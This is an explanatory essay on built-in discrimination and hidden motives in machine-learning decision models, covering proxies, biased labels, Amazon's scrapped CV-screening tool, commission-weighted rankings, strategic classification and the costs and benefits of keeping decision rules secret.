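# Built-in discrimination and hidden motives in machine learning systems, and transparency as a remedy

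## How decision models are built, and what opening them means

In machine learning, a training procedure derives a program's rule from examples, instead of a person writing it by hand. Employers use machine learning to sort job applications, welfare agencies to pick out claims for checking, and hospitals to advise doctors. A *decision model* scores, ranks or classifies people or options using a rule learned from data. The *decision-maker* is the organisation that builds, buys or uses the model, and a *decision-subject* is a person the model helps to make a decision about.

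Critics raise two main complaints about decision models. *Built-in discrimination* is unequal treatment of groups that comes from a model's data or design, whether or not anyone intended it. A *hidden motive* is an undisclosed purpose, usually the maker's own interest, that a system serves while appearing to serve its users or the public. Transparency is a common proposed remedy for both. In practice it means *inspection*, in which someone other than the maker examines the system or its record of errors.

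### From past records to a decision

Suppose a company receives more applications than its staff can read and wants a model to pick out the applicants to interview. It starts from its old applications, each with a recorded outcome, and must choose one outcome for the model to predict, called the *target label*. The company cares about who will do the job well, but no record states that directly. The obvious choice is "was hired", which the records already contain. This label is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the quality the company cares about. "Proxy" can also mean a stand-in for a protected trait such as sex or race. For example, an applicant's first name is a fairly good proxy for their sex, even if the CV never mentions it.

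Software then turns each CV into a list of numbers, its *features*, such as years of experience or how often certain words occur. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, each feature x has a weight w, and the score is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ.

The score, s, lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that the company's managers would have hired this applicant. Training begins with arbitrary weights, compares the scores of past applicants with their labels, and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the total penalty. The usual penalty for one record is −log s if the company hired the person and −log(1 − s) if it did not, so a confident wrong score receives a large penalty. The target label and the penalty together make up the model's *objective*. Larger models have millions or billions of weights instead of a handful, but they are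 trained in broadly the same way.

To turn scores into decisions, the company sets a threshold, say 0.6, and invites everyone who scores above it. Lowering the threshold lets in more unqualified people, while raising it turns away more qualified people. The company cannot determine from the data which mistake is worse.

People choose the label, the features, the objective and the threshold. Only the weights are learned from the data, and in this example the data record earlier managers' choices. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) begins with a real case of this kind. Amazon developed a model to screen CVs and found in testing that it perpetuated the technology industry's bias against women. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped the tool.

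An employer can now also give the CVs to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and ask it in plain words to rank them. What counts as a good candidate then depends on the instruction and the text the developer used to train the model, rather than on a "was hired" label.

### Wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals

Suppose next that 500 men and 500 women apply, that 200 in each group are qualified, and that the model sorts them like this:

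| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, invited | 160 | 120 |
| Qualified, refused (wrongful refusal) | 40 | 80 |
| Unqualified, invited (wrongful approval) | 60 | 30 |
| Unqualified, refused | 240 | 270 |
| Wrongful refusals as a share of the qualified | 20% | 40% |
| Wrongful approvals as a share of the unqualified | 20% | 10% |

The technical literature uses the terms "false positive" and "false negative" in different ways. Cofone and Strandburg call a decision positive when it benefits the decision-subject, so a wrongful approval is a false positive. In fraud detection, a "positive" is often a person under suspicion, so a false positive is an innocent person flagged by the system. Describing the error in plain words, such as "wrongful approval", avoids this confusion.

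The model's overall error rates are similar for men and women. It errs on 100 men and 110 women, or 20 and 22 percent. But a qualified woman is twice as likely to be refused as a qualified man, and an unqualified man is twice as likely to get an interview as an unqualified woman. Many researchers therefore ask for an *error profile*, the rates of wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals for each group, instead of a single accuracy figure. An overall figure can also hide a difference in accuracy between groups. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a model that is wrong in 10 percent of cases overall, but in 3 percent of cases for one group and 35 percent for another. This is possible if the second group makes up a little over a fifth of the applicants.

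The word "qualified" is the weak point of any such table, because a decision-maker who knew the right answer in every case would not need a model. Cofone and Strandburg list ways to approximate the right answer: review a sample of cases intensively, look back at how earlier decisions turned out, or use the records used to train or test the model. In hiring, old records are a poor standard. If "was hired" defines the right answer, a model that repeats the managers' old prejudices will appear accurate. Looking back at outcomes is also limited, because the company never sees how the people it rejected would have done the job.

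### Three terms from American law

Much of the research borrows its terms for unequal outcomes from American employment law. According to the National Law Review, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 recognises two kinds of discrimination. In *disparate treatment*, an employer intentionally treats a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* requires no proof of intent, so a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate.

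In the invented example, the company invites 150 of 500 women (30 percent) and 220 of 500 men (44 percent). The ratio of these rates is 0.68, well under 0.8. We can calculate this without access to the model or a judgement about who was qualified. It is a simple *outcome test*, a check of what a system does to different groups without examining how it works inside.

The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. In *Title VII and AI* (2023), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, was still explaining how existing requirements might apply to AI selection tools. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule, adopt an unconstitutional reading of the statute. The federal Office of Personnel Management then removed references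 to the guidelines from its own regulations. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

Disparate impact would remain law even if the agencies withdrew the guidelines, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for it. Researchers can also keep using the ratio whatever the agencies do, since it is just arithmetic.

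### Two usual assumptions

The account of training above leaves out what anybody wants. Engineers typically describe machine learning this way, and the description rests on two assumptions.

The *shared-goal assumption* is that the maker, the user, the decision-subject and the public all want the model to predict correctly. This is often roughly true in medicine, where the hospital, doctor and patient all want the scan read correctly. The assumption fails for a hiring model because the applicant wants an interview whether or not she is the best candidate, the employer wants good staff at low cost, the vendor wants to sell software, and the public has an interest in fair access to work.

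The effect of openness depends largely on what people are assumed to want from a model. *Strategic classification*, the mathematical study of models whose subjects adjust their data to suit themselves, normally assumes that people want a favourable prediction, whether or not it is true. Under that assumption, the effect of openness is ambiguous. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022) assumes instead that people want a correct prediction. The designer's task is then to cooperate with them rather than defend against them, and the designer benefits from telling them clearly how the model works.

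The *truthful-input assumption* is that the data fed into a model are true and that the model's existence does not change them. In technical terms, according to *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), machine learning relies on new cases following the same statistical distribution as the training data, and this can break down when a model makes important decisions about people's welfare. For example, applicants who find out which words raise a hiring model's score will put those words in their CVs. Most tools in practical use do not account for how people respond to their outputs, according to *Strategic Classification and the Quest for the Holy Grail*, a talk at a 2021 workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

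*Gaming* means changing one's recorded features to get a better decision without becoming better qualified for it. The review *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) distinguishes gaming from genuine improvement, and Cofone and Strandburg add a third response, correcting a model's mistakes. In their examples, an applicant who lies about work experience is gaming, and one who takes a course in software that the job requires has improved. An applicant who removes signs of her sex from her CV, because the model wrongly lowers her score for them, has corrected an error. All three may be invited instead of refused, but only the liar adds to the wrongful approvals.

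### How the two failures differ and overlap

Built-in discrimination concerns how a model treats groups, whereas a hidden motive concerns the model's purpose, so a model can have either without the other. Amazon's screening tool discriminated with no evident ulterior purpose, since a company gains little from overlooking good engineers. The reverse would be a vendor's screening tool that secretly added points for applicants who bought the vendor's CV-writing service. If men and women bought the service equally often, comparisons between them would show no disparity. The tool would still favor the vendor's customers, even though the employer was paying for a search for the best candidates.

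Built-in discrimination and hidden motives can also occur in the same system. An employer that wants to avoid the cost of parental leave could choose "worked five years without a long absence" as the target label and describe the result as a measure of commitment. The label would burden women and serve an aim the employer keeps to itself. The discrimination may also start as an accident, and the company may then discover the gap, work out what a repair would cost, and say nothing. Cofone and Strandburg treat carelessness, bias and self-interest alike as ways a decision-maker fails the public it ought to act for.

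An inspector therefore has to know which failure to look for. Counts by sex or race would reveal the burden on women in the parental-leave case, but not the vendor's bonus points. To find those, the inspector would have to examine the features and weights, or submit matched applications with and without the purchase.

### What there is to open, and to whom

"Opening the algorithm" can refer to at least six different things.

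| Part of the system | In the hiring example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program that reads CVs, runs the training and applies the threshold | The weights: the same code with other records gives a different model |
| Trained model | The features and their final weights | Where the weights came from; often unreadable in large models |
| Training data | The old CVs and their "was hired" labels | How training used them |
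| Objective | The target label and the penalty | Whether the result serves the stated aim |
| Explanation of one decision | "Refused mainly for short work experience" | How the model treats everyone else |
| Error profile | The rates of wrongful approval and refusal, by group | The cause of any gap |

Each of these also comes in weaker forms. Cofone and Strandburg mention general descriptions, statistics on where the data came from and whom they represent, code with the sensitive lines removed, and statements of the system's purpose. They concede that an outsider may learn very little from a general description, since a vendor can declare a commitment to fairness while its training data favour one group. But they argue that the parts can be disclosed separately. If Amazon had built a perfect model for finding engineers, it might reasonably keep the workings from Google and Meta but could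 still disclose its data, sources and labels.

Who sees a model matters as much as which part they see. Cofone and Strandburg regard disclosure to the public as the gold standard, though the public includes applicants who might game the model and rivals who might copy it. Decision-subjects may want only enough information to understand or contest their own result. Regulators and auditors can ask for far more and keep it confidential. Either the decision-maker or an outside body may choose the auditors, who usually work under a non-disclosure agreement. A court can restrict material to the parties' lawyers and experts through a protective order, or a judge can read it in private.

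Showing a model only to a narrow audience reduces the risk of gaming and copying, but it relies on intermediaries with their own interests, such as an auditor who depends on the audited company for fees. Judging a hiring model also takes knowledge of both data science and hiring, and a single body seldom has both.

### Deliberate secrecy and technical opacity

A system can be closed to outsiders for two reasons. The first is *deliberate secrecy*, where the decision-maker could show how the system works but chooses not to. New York City assigns children to schools by a matching procedure that combines priority rules with random lottery numbers, which a patient parent could presumably follow on paper. According to Cofone and Strandburg, the city does not disclose the process to parents, and officials defend this by citing trade secrets and the fear that parents would game it.

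*Technical opacity* means that nobody, including the model's makers, can meaningfully follow how its many weights turn a CV into a score. An order to publish the model would end deliberate secrecy but do much less about technical opacity, because publishing a billion weights hardly makes them easier to understand.

In practice the two overlap, because the decision-maker also chooses the type of model. It may choose an unreadable one where a readable one would have done nearly as well, and then say the model is too complex to explain. The loss of accuracy from using a readable model varies, but Cofone and Strandburg think it is often small. Even with a completely unreadable model, a company can say what target label it used and where its records came from, and count the model's errors for each group.

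## Theory: how discrimination and hidden motives enter a model

Training fits a model to its target label, whatever that label is. If everyone concerned wanted the same thing, the only failures would be poor predictions, which more data or better training would usually reduce. When goals differ, better training can make matters worse, because the model then optimizes the decision-maker's chosen objective more exactly and gives no weight to anything that objective leaves out.

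The best-known account of how this leads to discrimination is a work of legal scholarship, Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). They argue that the discrimination is almost always an unintended by-product of using the model rather than a programmer's conscious choice, which makes its source unusually hard to find or to explain to a court. They describe five routes to discrimination, four of which need no bad intent. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) summarises the same five for the EEOC.

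### Labels, records, features and proxies

Discrimination and hidden motives can enter a model through the choice of target label. Barocas and Selbst note that reasonable people will disagree about how to define a "good" employee, and that each definition may burden protected groups to a different degree. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists some typical labels: number of sales for a sales representative, a year's retention for a flight attendant, and average client rating for a tutor. Students' ratings of their instructors are known to be biased, so a model that predicts a tutor's ratings perfectly will predict the bias too. The label may also suit the developer better than the public. In another of the paper's examples, the police want to maximise speeding tickets while society wants safer roads. A health-care model may predict what patients will cost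 instead of how ill they are.

Discrimination can also enter through the training records. Past prejudice may have affected the judgements in them, as when an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or has rated disabled workers below colleagues who perform no better. A computer cannot detect this and treats the judgements as fact. The records may also cover the wrong people. If a company employs few older workers, and those who excel have different backgrounds from its younger stars, training will give little weight to what the successful older workers have in common. Wang and colleagues note that the hiring company HireVue trains its models on people its clients have already hired, who are not a random sample of applicants. The sample can get worse with use, because members of a group that the model assesses poorly may stop applying, which leaves even fewer examples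 of them.

The choice of features matters because no employer can record everything relevant about an applicant. Many rely on the reputation of the applicant's university, which is free to look up but may reveal little about job skills. Barocas and Selbst observe that members of some protected groups graduate from prestigious universities at lower rates, so employers who rely on reputation will overlook capable people in those groups more often. More detailed information could correct this, but it costs money to collect.

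The last of these four routes is the use of a proxy for a protected trait. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit, found that one of the best predictors was the distance between home and work. American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, so distance can also be a proxy for race, and Evolv left it out. Other companies kept it. Unlike the other routes, this one can be a problem even when the model is right, since people with long commutes may well leave sooner. Barocas and Selbst call such models "too good", and they see no obvious way to decide how closely a feature must correlate with a protected trait to be worrying, or how useful it must be to justify using it anyway.

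Prince and Schwarcz (2023) define "proxy discrimination" more narrowly, as a neutral-looking practice that is useful to the firm at least partly *because* it burdens a protected group. Under this definition, using employees' distance from work to predict quitting would be proxy discrimination if some of its predictive power came from revealing their race, but not if distance predicted quitting only through the strain of the commute. The firm may know that the practice works without knowing which of these is true.

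### Masking

The fifth route, *masking*, is intentional discrimination hidden behind a model. For example, an employer might look for features that reliably reveal race or sex without appearing to, then base its decisions on them. *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination* describes a similar case in which a lender guesses people's race from their tastes and refuses them loans. An employer could also hide its intent through the label, as in the earlier parental-leave example.

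Barocas and Selbst consider masking possible but a lesser worry than unintended discrimination. They argue that employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from such an elaborate disguise. The argument is fairly convincing for an employer who acts from prejudice alone, but weaker where discrimination saves money, since the employer then has a financial reason to set up the disguise. Disguise has also become easier. An employer who screens CVs with a large language model could add a biased criterion in one line of instructions, although that line would be damning evidence if anyone found it.

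### A model that reproduces its managers' judgement

Biased labels are hard to detect using only the labeled data. Suppose 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B applied to a company, and half of each group were qualified. Managers marked 90 percent of the qualified people in group A as good, but only 60 percent of those in group B, and they marked no unqualified people as good.

| | Group A | Group B |
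|---|---|---|
| Qualified, marked good | 450 | 300 |
| Qualified, not marked good | 50 | 200 |
| Unqualified, not marked good | 500 | 500 |
| Share truly qualified | 50% | 50% |
| Share marked good | 45% | 30% |

A model that learned these labels perfectly would approve 45 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. If the company tested it against the same labels, it would find no errors in either group. But the model would wrongly refuse 10 percent of the qualified people in group A and 40 percent of those in group B.

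A model that approves exactly the 1,000 qualified people would make 250 mistakes in 2,000 cases when measured against the managers' labels, an accuracy of 87.5 percent. It would also appear to favour group B, because it approves 200 of the 700 people labelled "not good" in that group (29 percent), compared with 50 of the 550 in group A (9 percent). A company that trusted its labels would therefore reject the correct model as inaccurate and biased.

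A model can't realistically learn every label perfectly, because a CV rarely shows why a manager passed over a particular person. Suppose instead that the only useful information in the features is whether each person is qualified and which group they belong to. The best possible model then gives qualified people in group A a score of 0.9, qualified people in group B 0.6, and everyone else 0. The average scores are again 0.45 and 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the company would invite every qualified person in both groups, and the gap would vanish. With a threshold of 0.7, it would invite every qualified person in group A and nobody from group B. The same would happen if it had 500 interview places and filled them from the top of the list. In both cases, the managers' three-to-two bias would turn into complete exclusion of group B.

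*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) analyses a case in which only group B's labels are wrong. Each person in the group who deserves a positive label has a fixed chance of getting a negative one. If that chance is high enough, most of the people in group B who deserve a positive label get a negative one. The yes-or-no model that is most accurate on those labels then rejects everyone in group B.

Deleting the column that records each person's group solves the problem if nothing else in the data is related to group membership, since every qualified person then gets the same score, 0.75. But suppose the data include a neighbourhood where 80 percent of group B and 20 percent of group A live, whether or not they are qualified. The best score for a qualified person from that neighbourhood is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66, and for a qualified person from elsewhere it is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.84.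 If the company fills 500 places with the highest scorers, it invites 400 people from group A and 100 from group B, and turns away the 100 qualified people in group A who live in the neighbourhood. Where people live is unrelated to their ability to do the job. It helps to predict the labels only because it helps to identify group B, which makes this proxy discrimination in Prince and Schwarcz's sense.

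A perfect proxy would restore the whole gap, and several weak ones together can come close. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, calls features that carry a protected trait in this way "redundant encodings". Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, concludes that blocking information about protected traits will rarely protect anyone. He also describes a legal conflict in which a decision-maker must ignore the trait to avoid disparate treatment but consider it to avoid disparate impact. He proposes altering the training data before the model learns from them. Barocas and Selbst are less hopeful, since there is often no obvious way to correct records that past discrimination has tainted. The correction is easy in the example only because we invented the true figures.

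Comparing approval rates would suggest discrimination here, since 30 percent is only two-thirds of 45 percent. But the company could reply that fewer people in group B were qualified, and cite the managers' ratings as proof. American law partly supports this reply. As Barocas and Selbst explain, an employer can defend a practice as a business necessity if it predicts later job performance, and these models are designed to find such correlations. If biased managers also rate the people they hire, the ratings will keep matching the model's predictions.

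Answering the company requires evidence of ability that does not come from the managers, such as a work test given to a sample of applicants that includes people the managers marked down. Researchers seldom have such evidence. According to *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), many popular fairness measures treat the labels as correct, and researchers often acknowledge that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias.

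### Amazon's hiring tool

The Amazon case involved several of these routes at once. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relied on five people familiar with the project. Amazon began building the recruiting programs in 2014, with a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, covering some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The tool gave each candidate one to five stars.

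By 2015 the company had realised that the tool's ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills but favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to treat the problem terms neutrally, but Dastin's sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. The models had 50,000 terms available, and others among them could also correlate with gender.

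Dastin attributes the bias to the training data, ten years of CVs that came mostly from men, but this does not fully explain it. If Amazon had hired female and male applicants at the same rate, penalising the word "women's" would have done little to improve a model's predictions of who was hired, however rare the word was. Either the recorded outcomes were worse for women, or the models scored applicants by their resemblance to past candidates, in which case the word's rarity alone could have lowered women's scores. Dastin does not report the target label, so the case is good evidence that the models used proxies but weaker evidence of prejudice in the labels.

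How much harm the tool did is also uncertain. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the results. The company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, both because of the sex bias and because the tool often recommended unqualified people, with results close to random.

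Amazon now uses machine learning to move some applicants for certain jobs forward without waiting for a recruiter to review their CVs. Everyone else's CV goes to the recruiting team. Amazon says successful candidates tend to be more diverse when it uses this tool.

### A ranking that serves its owner

A hidden motive can enter a system even when every label is true. Suppose a website ranks offers, say hotel rooms, and tells users that the best matches come first. It actually sorts them by

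score = relevance + λ × commission,

where λ (lambda) sets how much the site's own income counts. Offer X has a relevance of 0.70 and pays a commission of 0.10. Offer Y is more relevant, at 0.80, but pays only 0.02. With λ = 0, Y comes first. With λ = 2, X scores 0.70 + 0.20 = 0.90 and Y scores 0.80 + 0.04 = 0.84, so the worse match wins. The order changes at λ = 1.25, where the extra commission exactly makes up for the lost relevance.

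A user would have trouble noticing this, because X is still a decent match and the user sees neither the relevance scores nor the commissions. As with the CV vendor's secret bonus points, comparing groups would reveal nothing if everyone sees the same list, but someone who could read the code would find λ at once. An outsider who knew the commissions could also check whether offers with high commissions rank above equally good ones.

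The owner could get the same result without λ. Suppose relevance is the probability that the user will book, and the site trains a model to predict its income from showing each offer. X is then worth 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.070 and Y is worth 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016, so X ranks first. The code would contain no suspicious term, because the motive is in the choice of target label. The owner could defend the label as a measure of what customers buy.

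None of this is a hidden motive if the site tells users that commissions affect the order.

### Why decision-makers allow it

A *principal-agent problem* arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different interests and knows more about the work. Cofone and Strandburg apply this idea to decision models, with the public as principal and the decision-maker as agent. The application is straightforward for government agencies. For private companies, they argue that laws such as those against discrimination give employers, landlords and lenders duties to the public, so these businesses also act on the public's behalf in those matters. Someone who thinks a company owes the public nothing beyond obeying the law may find this unconvincing, and Cofone and Strandburg leave open how far such duties should go. The incentives they describe do not depend on whether companies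 have these duties.

The main incentive to keep a bad model is that the decision-maker would have to pay for a better one, while other people bear most of the cost of the bad one. Suppose a more careful assessment would cost an employer $50,000 a year and prevent 40 wrongful refusals. Each refusal costs the applicant $5,000 in lost pay and costs the employer $500 because it hires a slightly worse recruit. The improvement is worth $220,000 to everyone together but only $20,000 to the employer, so the employer keeps the cheap proxy even if no one there dislikes the applicants.

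A second distortion arises because decision-makers try to avoid the mistakes that other people notice and blame them for, and neglect the rest. Releasing a defendant who commits another crime makes the news, while detaining someone who would have done no harm usually does not. A benefits agency may guard against wrongful approvals because its overseers see them and because each approval costs money, even though refusing food aid to a family that needs it is almost certainly worse than giving it to one that does not. The agency can also approve too readily, if refusals bring more complaints than it wants to handle. Groups with little influence are likely to get the worst decisions, since they have fewer resources to complain or appeal.

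Cofone and Strandburg argue that automation shifts discretion to the people who design or buy the system, rather than solving the problem by removing self-interested people from the process, as is often supposed. At Amazon, they argue, a single design choice, to train on the company's old hiring data, replaced many separate biased decisions by recruiters. One choice should be easier to examine than thousands of small ones, but only for someone who is allowed to see it.

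### When the evaluator has its own goals

Cofone and Strandburg mostly describe decision-makers who do too little of what the public wants. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) also allows for an evaluator whose goals differ from the public's. Most mathematical work on gaming has two players, an evaluator who tries to measure people and a subject who tries to score well. The paper adds society as a third.

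Their model starts from S, the set of all possible states a person could be in, each described in complete detail. Four subsets of S matter:

- Iₛ, the states society wants the evaluation to pick out
- Iₑ, the states the evaluator wants
- P, the states that pass the test
- R, the states the person can reach with the effort available

A state can be inside or outside each subset, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The authors illustrate them with an imaginary law firm that invites applicants to play golf, because it wants people from wealthy families and golf is a proxy for such a background. Leaving R aside, four of the cases look like this:

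| Candidate | In Iₛ: a good lawyer | In Iₑ: the background the firm wants | In P: passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong record, grew up playing golf | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong record, learned golf at law school | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strong record, never played, few chances to network | Yes | No | No |
| Weak record, grew up playing golf | No | Yes | Yes |

In a two-player model, the student who takes golf lessons is gaming the firm's test. When the model also includes society, she is a good lawyer getting around an unfair barrier, and the firm's test deserves the scrutiny. On this account, an evaluation is good when P matches Iₛ, so that the people who pass are the people society wants to pass.

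An evaluator and its subjects can also both benefit from a practice that harms society, as grade inflation shows. Students like high grades, and universities like satisfied students who find jobs and later donate money. Neither has much reason to complain, though employers learn less from the grades. Similarly, a lack of complaints from the people a decision model evaluates is poor evidence that the model serves the public.

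### Telling bad faith from carelessness

Both accounts explain why a model might fail the public, but neither gives a reliable way to tell whether anyone meant it to. Two companies could train on the 45 and 30 percent labels, one without ever thinking about them and the other knowing they were biased and liking the result. Their models would have the same weights and make the same mistakes, so nobody could tell the companies apart by examining the finished models.

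Cofone and Strandburg treat the error profile as a source of clues. They are most suspicious when a disadvantaged group gets worse decisions than a dominant one, or when wrongful refusals far outnumber wrongful approvals for no good social reason. But they accept that an imbalance is "not conclusive", because a decision-maker may have less data on one group, or one kind of mistake may be harder to prevent. They would use such patterns to demand an explanation and further disclosure, not as proof of guilt. This seems right, but equal error profiles can also mislead. Cofone and Strandburg say that equal profiles make it reasonable to conclude that a model is unbiased. That holds if the profile is measured against the right decisions, as they define it. Measured against the managers' labels, the biased model in the example had a perfect profile for both groups.

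Laufer and colleagues face a similar difficulty, because an outsider can observe P and argue about Iₛ but cannot see Iₑ, which is in the evaluator's head. If the wrong people pass, the evaluator may have wanted them to, or may have wanted the right thing and measured it badly. Laufer and colleagues admit that these cases are not always easy to tell apart, and that the difficulty of measurement gives evaluators "wiggle room" to escape criticism. They suggest that telling them apart gets easier over time. For example, a university department that blames wider barriers for its lack of diversity becomes harder to believe as its hiring stays the same year after year.

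Who benefits from a system's mistakes is another possible clue to whether they were deliberate, but carelessness can also produce mistakes that favour the maker. A careless company still notices the mistakes that cost it money and fixes those first, so after a few years the remaining ones will tend to favour the company.

The better evidence of intent lies outside the model, in what its makers knew, what alternatives they considered, and what they did once they learned of the problem. A λ of 2 in the code of a "relevance" ranking is hard to explain as an accident. A biased label is easy to explain as an accident at first, but much harder once someone has reported the bias. By this standard Amazon looks careless rather than dishonest, since it found the bias in its own tool, tried to remove it and eventually gave up the project. But the tool was also bad at finding qualified people, so Amazon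 had little to lose by giving it up, and the case doesn't show what a company would do with a biased tool that made money.

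## Theory: false inputs and secret rules

Biased labels and hidden purposes can spoil a model even if the people being judged supply honest data. But people may also game a model, and decision-makers often cite this risk, along with trade secrecy, when they refuse to publish their rules. Whether the risk of gaming justifies secrecy depends on how people would act if they knew the rule, compared with how they would act if they didn't.

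### The basic model

Strategic classification, as Hardt and colleagues formulated it, is a game in which the decision-maker moves first. In Podimata's account, the decision-maker announces a rule and commits to it. Each person sees the rule and changes their features only if a favourable decision is worth more to them than the change would cost. The decision-maker never sees the original features, but it knows what people want and what changes cost them. It can therefore work out how people would respond to any rule and choose the one that produces the fewest mistakes after they have responded. In the basic version, every change is gaming and leaves the person's real qualification as it was.

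Suppose a college admits applicants by a test score, and an applicant is qualified if they would score 60 or more without coaching. Coaching raises the score but teaches nothing useful. A place is worth 1 to every applicant, and each extra point costs 0.1. Applicants buy coaching if the total cost is no more than 1, so they can raise their scores by at most 10 points.

If the college announces a bar of 60, everyone with an honest score of 50 to 59 climbs to 60 and gets in. If it announces 70 instead, an applicant at 60 can just reach it, while one at 59 would need 11 points, at a cost of 1.1. The college now admits exactly the qualified applicants, even though everyone knows the rule. Hardt and colleagues proved more generally that, for some kinds of cost, a decision-maker can get as close as it likes to the best possible accuracy with a public rule.

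Qualified applicants pay for this accuracy, because those who score 60 to 69 must now buy coaching to get a place they already deserved. If there is one applicant at each of these scores, they spend 5.5 in total, and the applicant at 60 spends as much as the place is worth. Researchers call the cost a rule imposes on qualified people its *social burden*.

### Unequal costs

Now suppose coaching costs 0.2 per point for half of the applicants, group B, perhaps because they live far from any coaching school. They can raise their scores by only 5 points. With the bar at 70, qualified applicants in group B who score 60 to 64 cannot reach it. A bar of 65 would admit them, but it would also admit unqualified applicants from group A.

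| Announced bar | Group A, wrongly admitted | Group B, wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | Scores 55 to 59 | Nobody |
| 67 | Scores 57 to 59 | Scores 60 and 61 |
| 70 | Nobody | Scores 60 to 64 |

With one applicant from each group at each score, any single bar from 65 to 70 produces five mistakes. All the wrongly admitted applicants are in group A, and all the wrongly refused ones are in group B. If group A is larger, or if the college would rather lose a qualified student than admit an unqualified one, its best bar moves towards 70 and it refuses more of group B. Separate bars of 70 for group A and 65 for group B would remove every mistake, but the law often forbids applying different rules to different groups.

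*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that the same pattern appears with many features and more general costs. The proof assumes that any given change costs the disadvantaged group at least as much as the advantaged one, that no change makes anyone better qualified, and that the decision-maker knows each group's costs and true standard but must use one rule for both. Unequal costs are therefore another source of built-in discrimination, even without prejudice, biased labels or ignorance on the decision-maker's part.

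Subsidising group B, an obvious remedy, can leave both groups worse off, as Hu and colleagues found. This can happen in the college example. Suppose the college dislikes wrongful refusals more than wrongful approvals, and so sets the bar at 65. It then offers to pay half of group B's coaching costs. Everyone can now raise their score by up to 10 points, so the college raises the bar to 70 and makes no mistakes. The college benefits, but nobody in group B does. The same members of group B are admitted as before, but the applicant at 65, who used to need no coaching, now pays 0.5, and the one at 64 pays 0.6 instead of 0.2. In group A, the unqualified applicants lose their places and many of the qualified ones pay more.

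### When people guess a secret rule

If applicants didn't know the bar and bought no coaching, the college could leave it at 60. It would admit exactly the qualified applicants, and nobody would waste money. In this example, perfect secrecy would work better than even the best public rule.

The difficulty is that secrets leak, and that people can learn a rule by watching whom it accepts. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, mention the German credit-scoring system SCHUFA, whose secret formula a crowdsourced project tried to reconstruct from records that members of the public donated. They analyse a decision-maker that designs a rule f to withstand gaming but then hides it. People see a sample of other people's features and decisions, form an estimate f̂ of the rule, and respond to that. The *price of opacity* is

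err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where err(f, f̂) is the share of wrong decisions when people respond to their estimate, and err(f, f) is the share when they respond to the rule itself. If the price is positive, publishing the rule would make the decisions more accurate.

A small error in applicants' estimate of the bar can have a large effect. Suppose coaching costs every applicant 0.1 a point, and the college hides its bar of 70, which applicants believe is 68. Those at 60 to 67 buy just enough coaching to reach 68, those at 68 and 69 buy none, and the college refuses all ten. The estimate was wrong about only two scores, but all ten applicants would have got in if they had known the bar. Guessing too high does less damage. If applicants believed the bar was 72, those at 60 and 61 would give up, and the other qualified applicants would get in, some after buying more coaching than they needed.

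Ghalme and colleagues define the *enlargement set*, E, as the people whose outcome depends on whether they respond to the rule or to the estimate. They prove that the price of opacity is positive whenever E's share of the population is more than twice err(f, f), the public rule's error rate. Each person in E gets opposite decisions when the rule is public and when it is hidden, so exactly one of the two is a mistake. Hiding the rule corrects the public rule's mistakes within E, which are at most err(f, f) of the population, and creates a mistake for everyone else in E. If a public rule is wrong in 5 percent of cases, for example, hiding it creates more mistakes than it corrects once secrecy changes more than 10 percent of the outcomes.

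Secrecy can also help the decision-maker. Suppose the college had carelessly set its bar at 60 and applicants believed it was 58. Those scoring 50 to 59 would all fall short, but they would all have got in if the bar of 60 had been public. Secrecy is most useful to a decision-maker that has not prepared its rule for publication.

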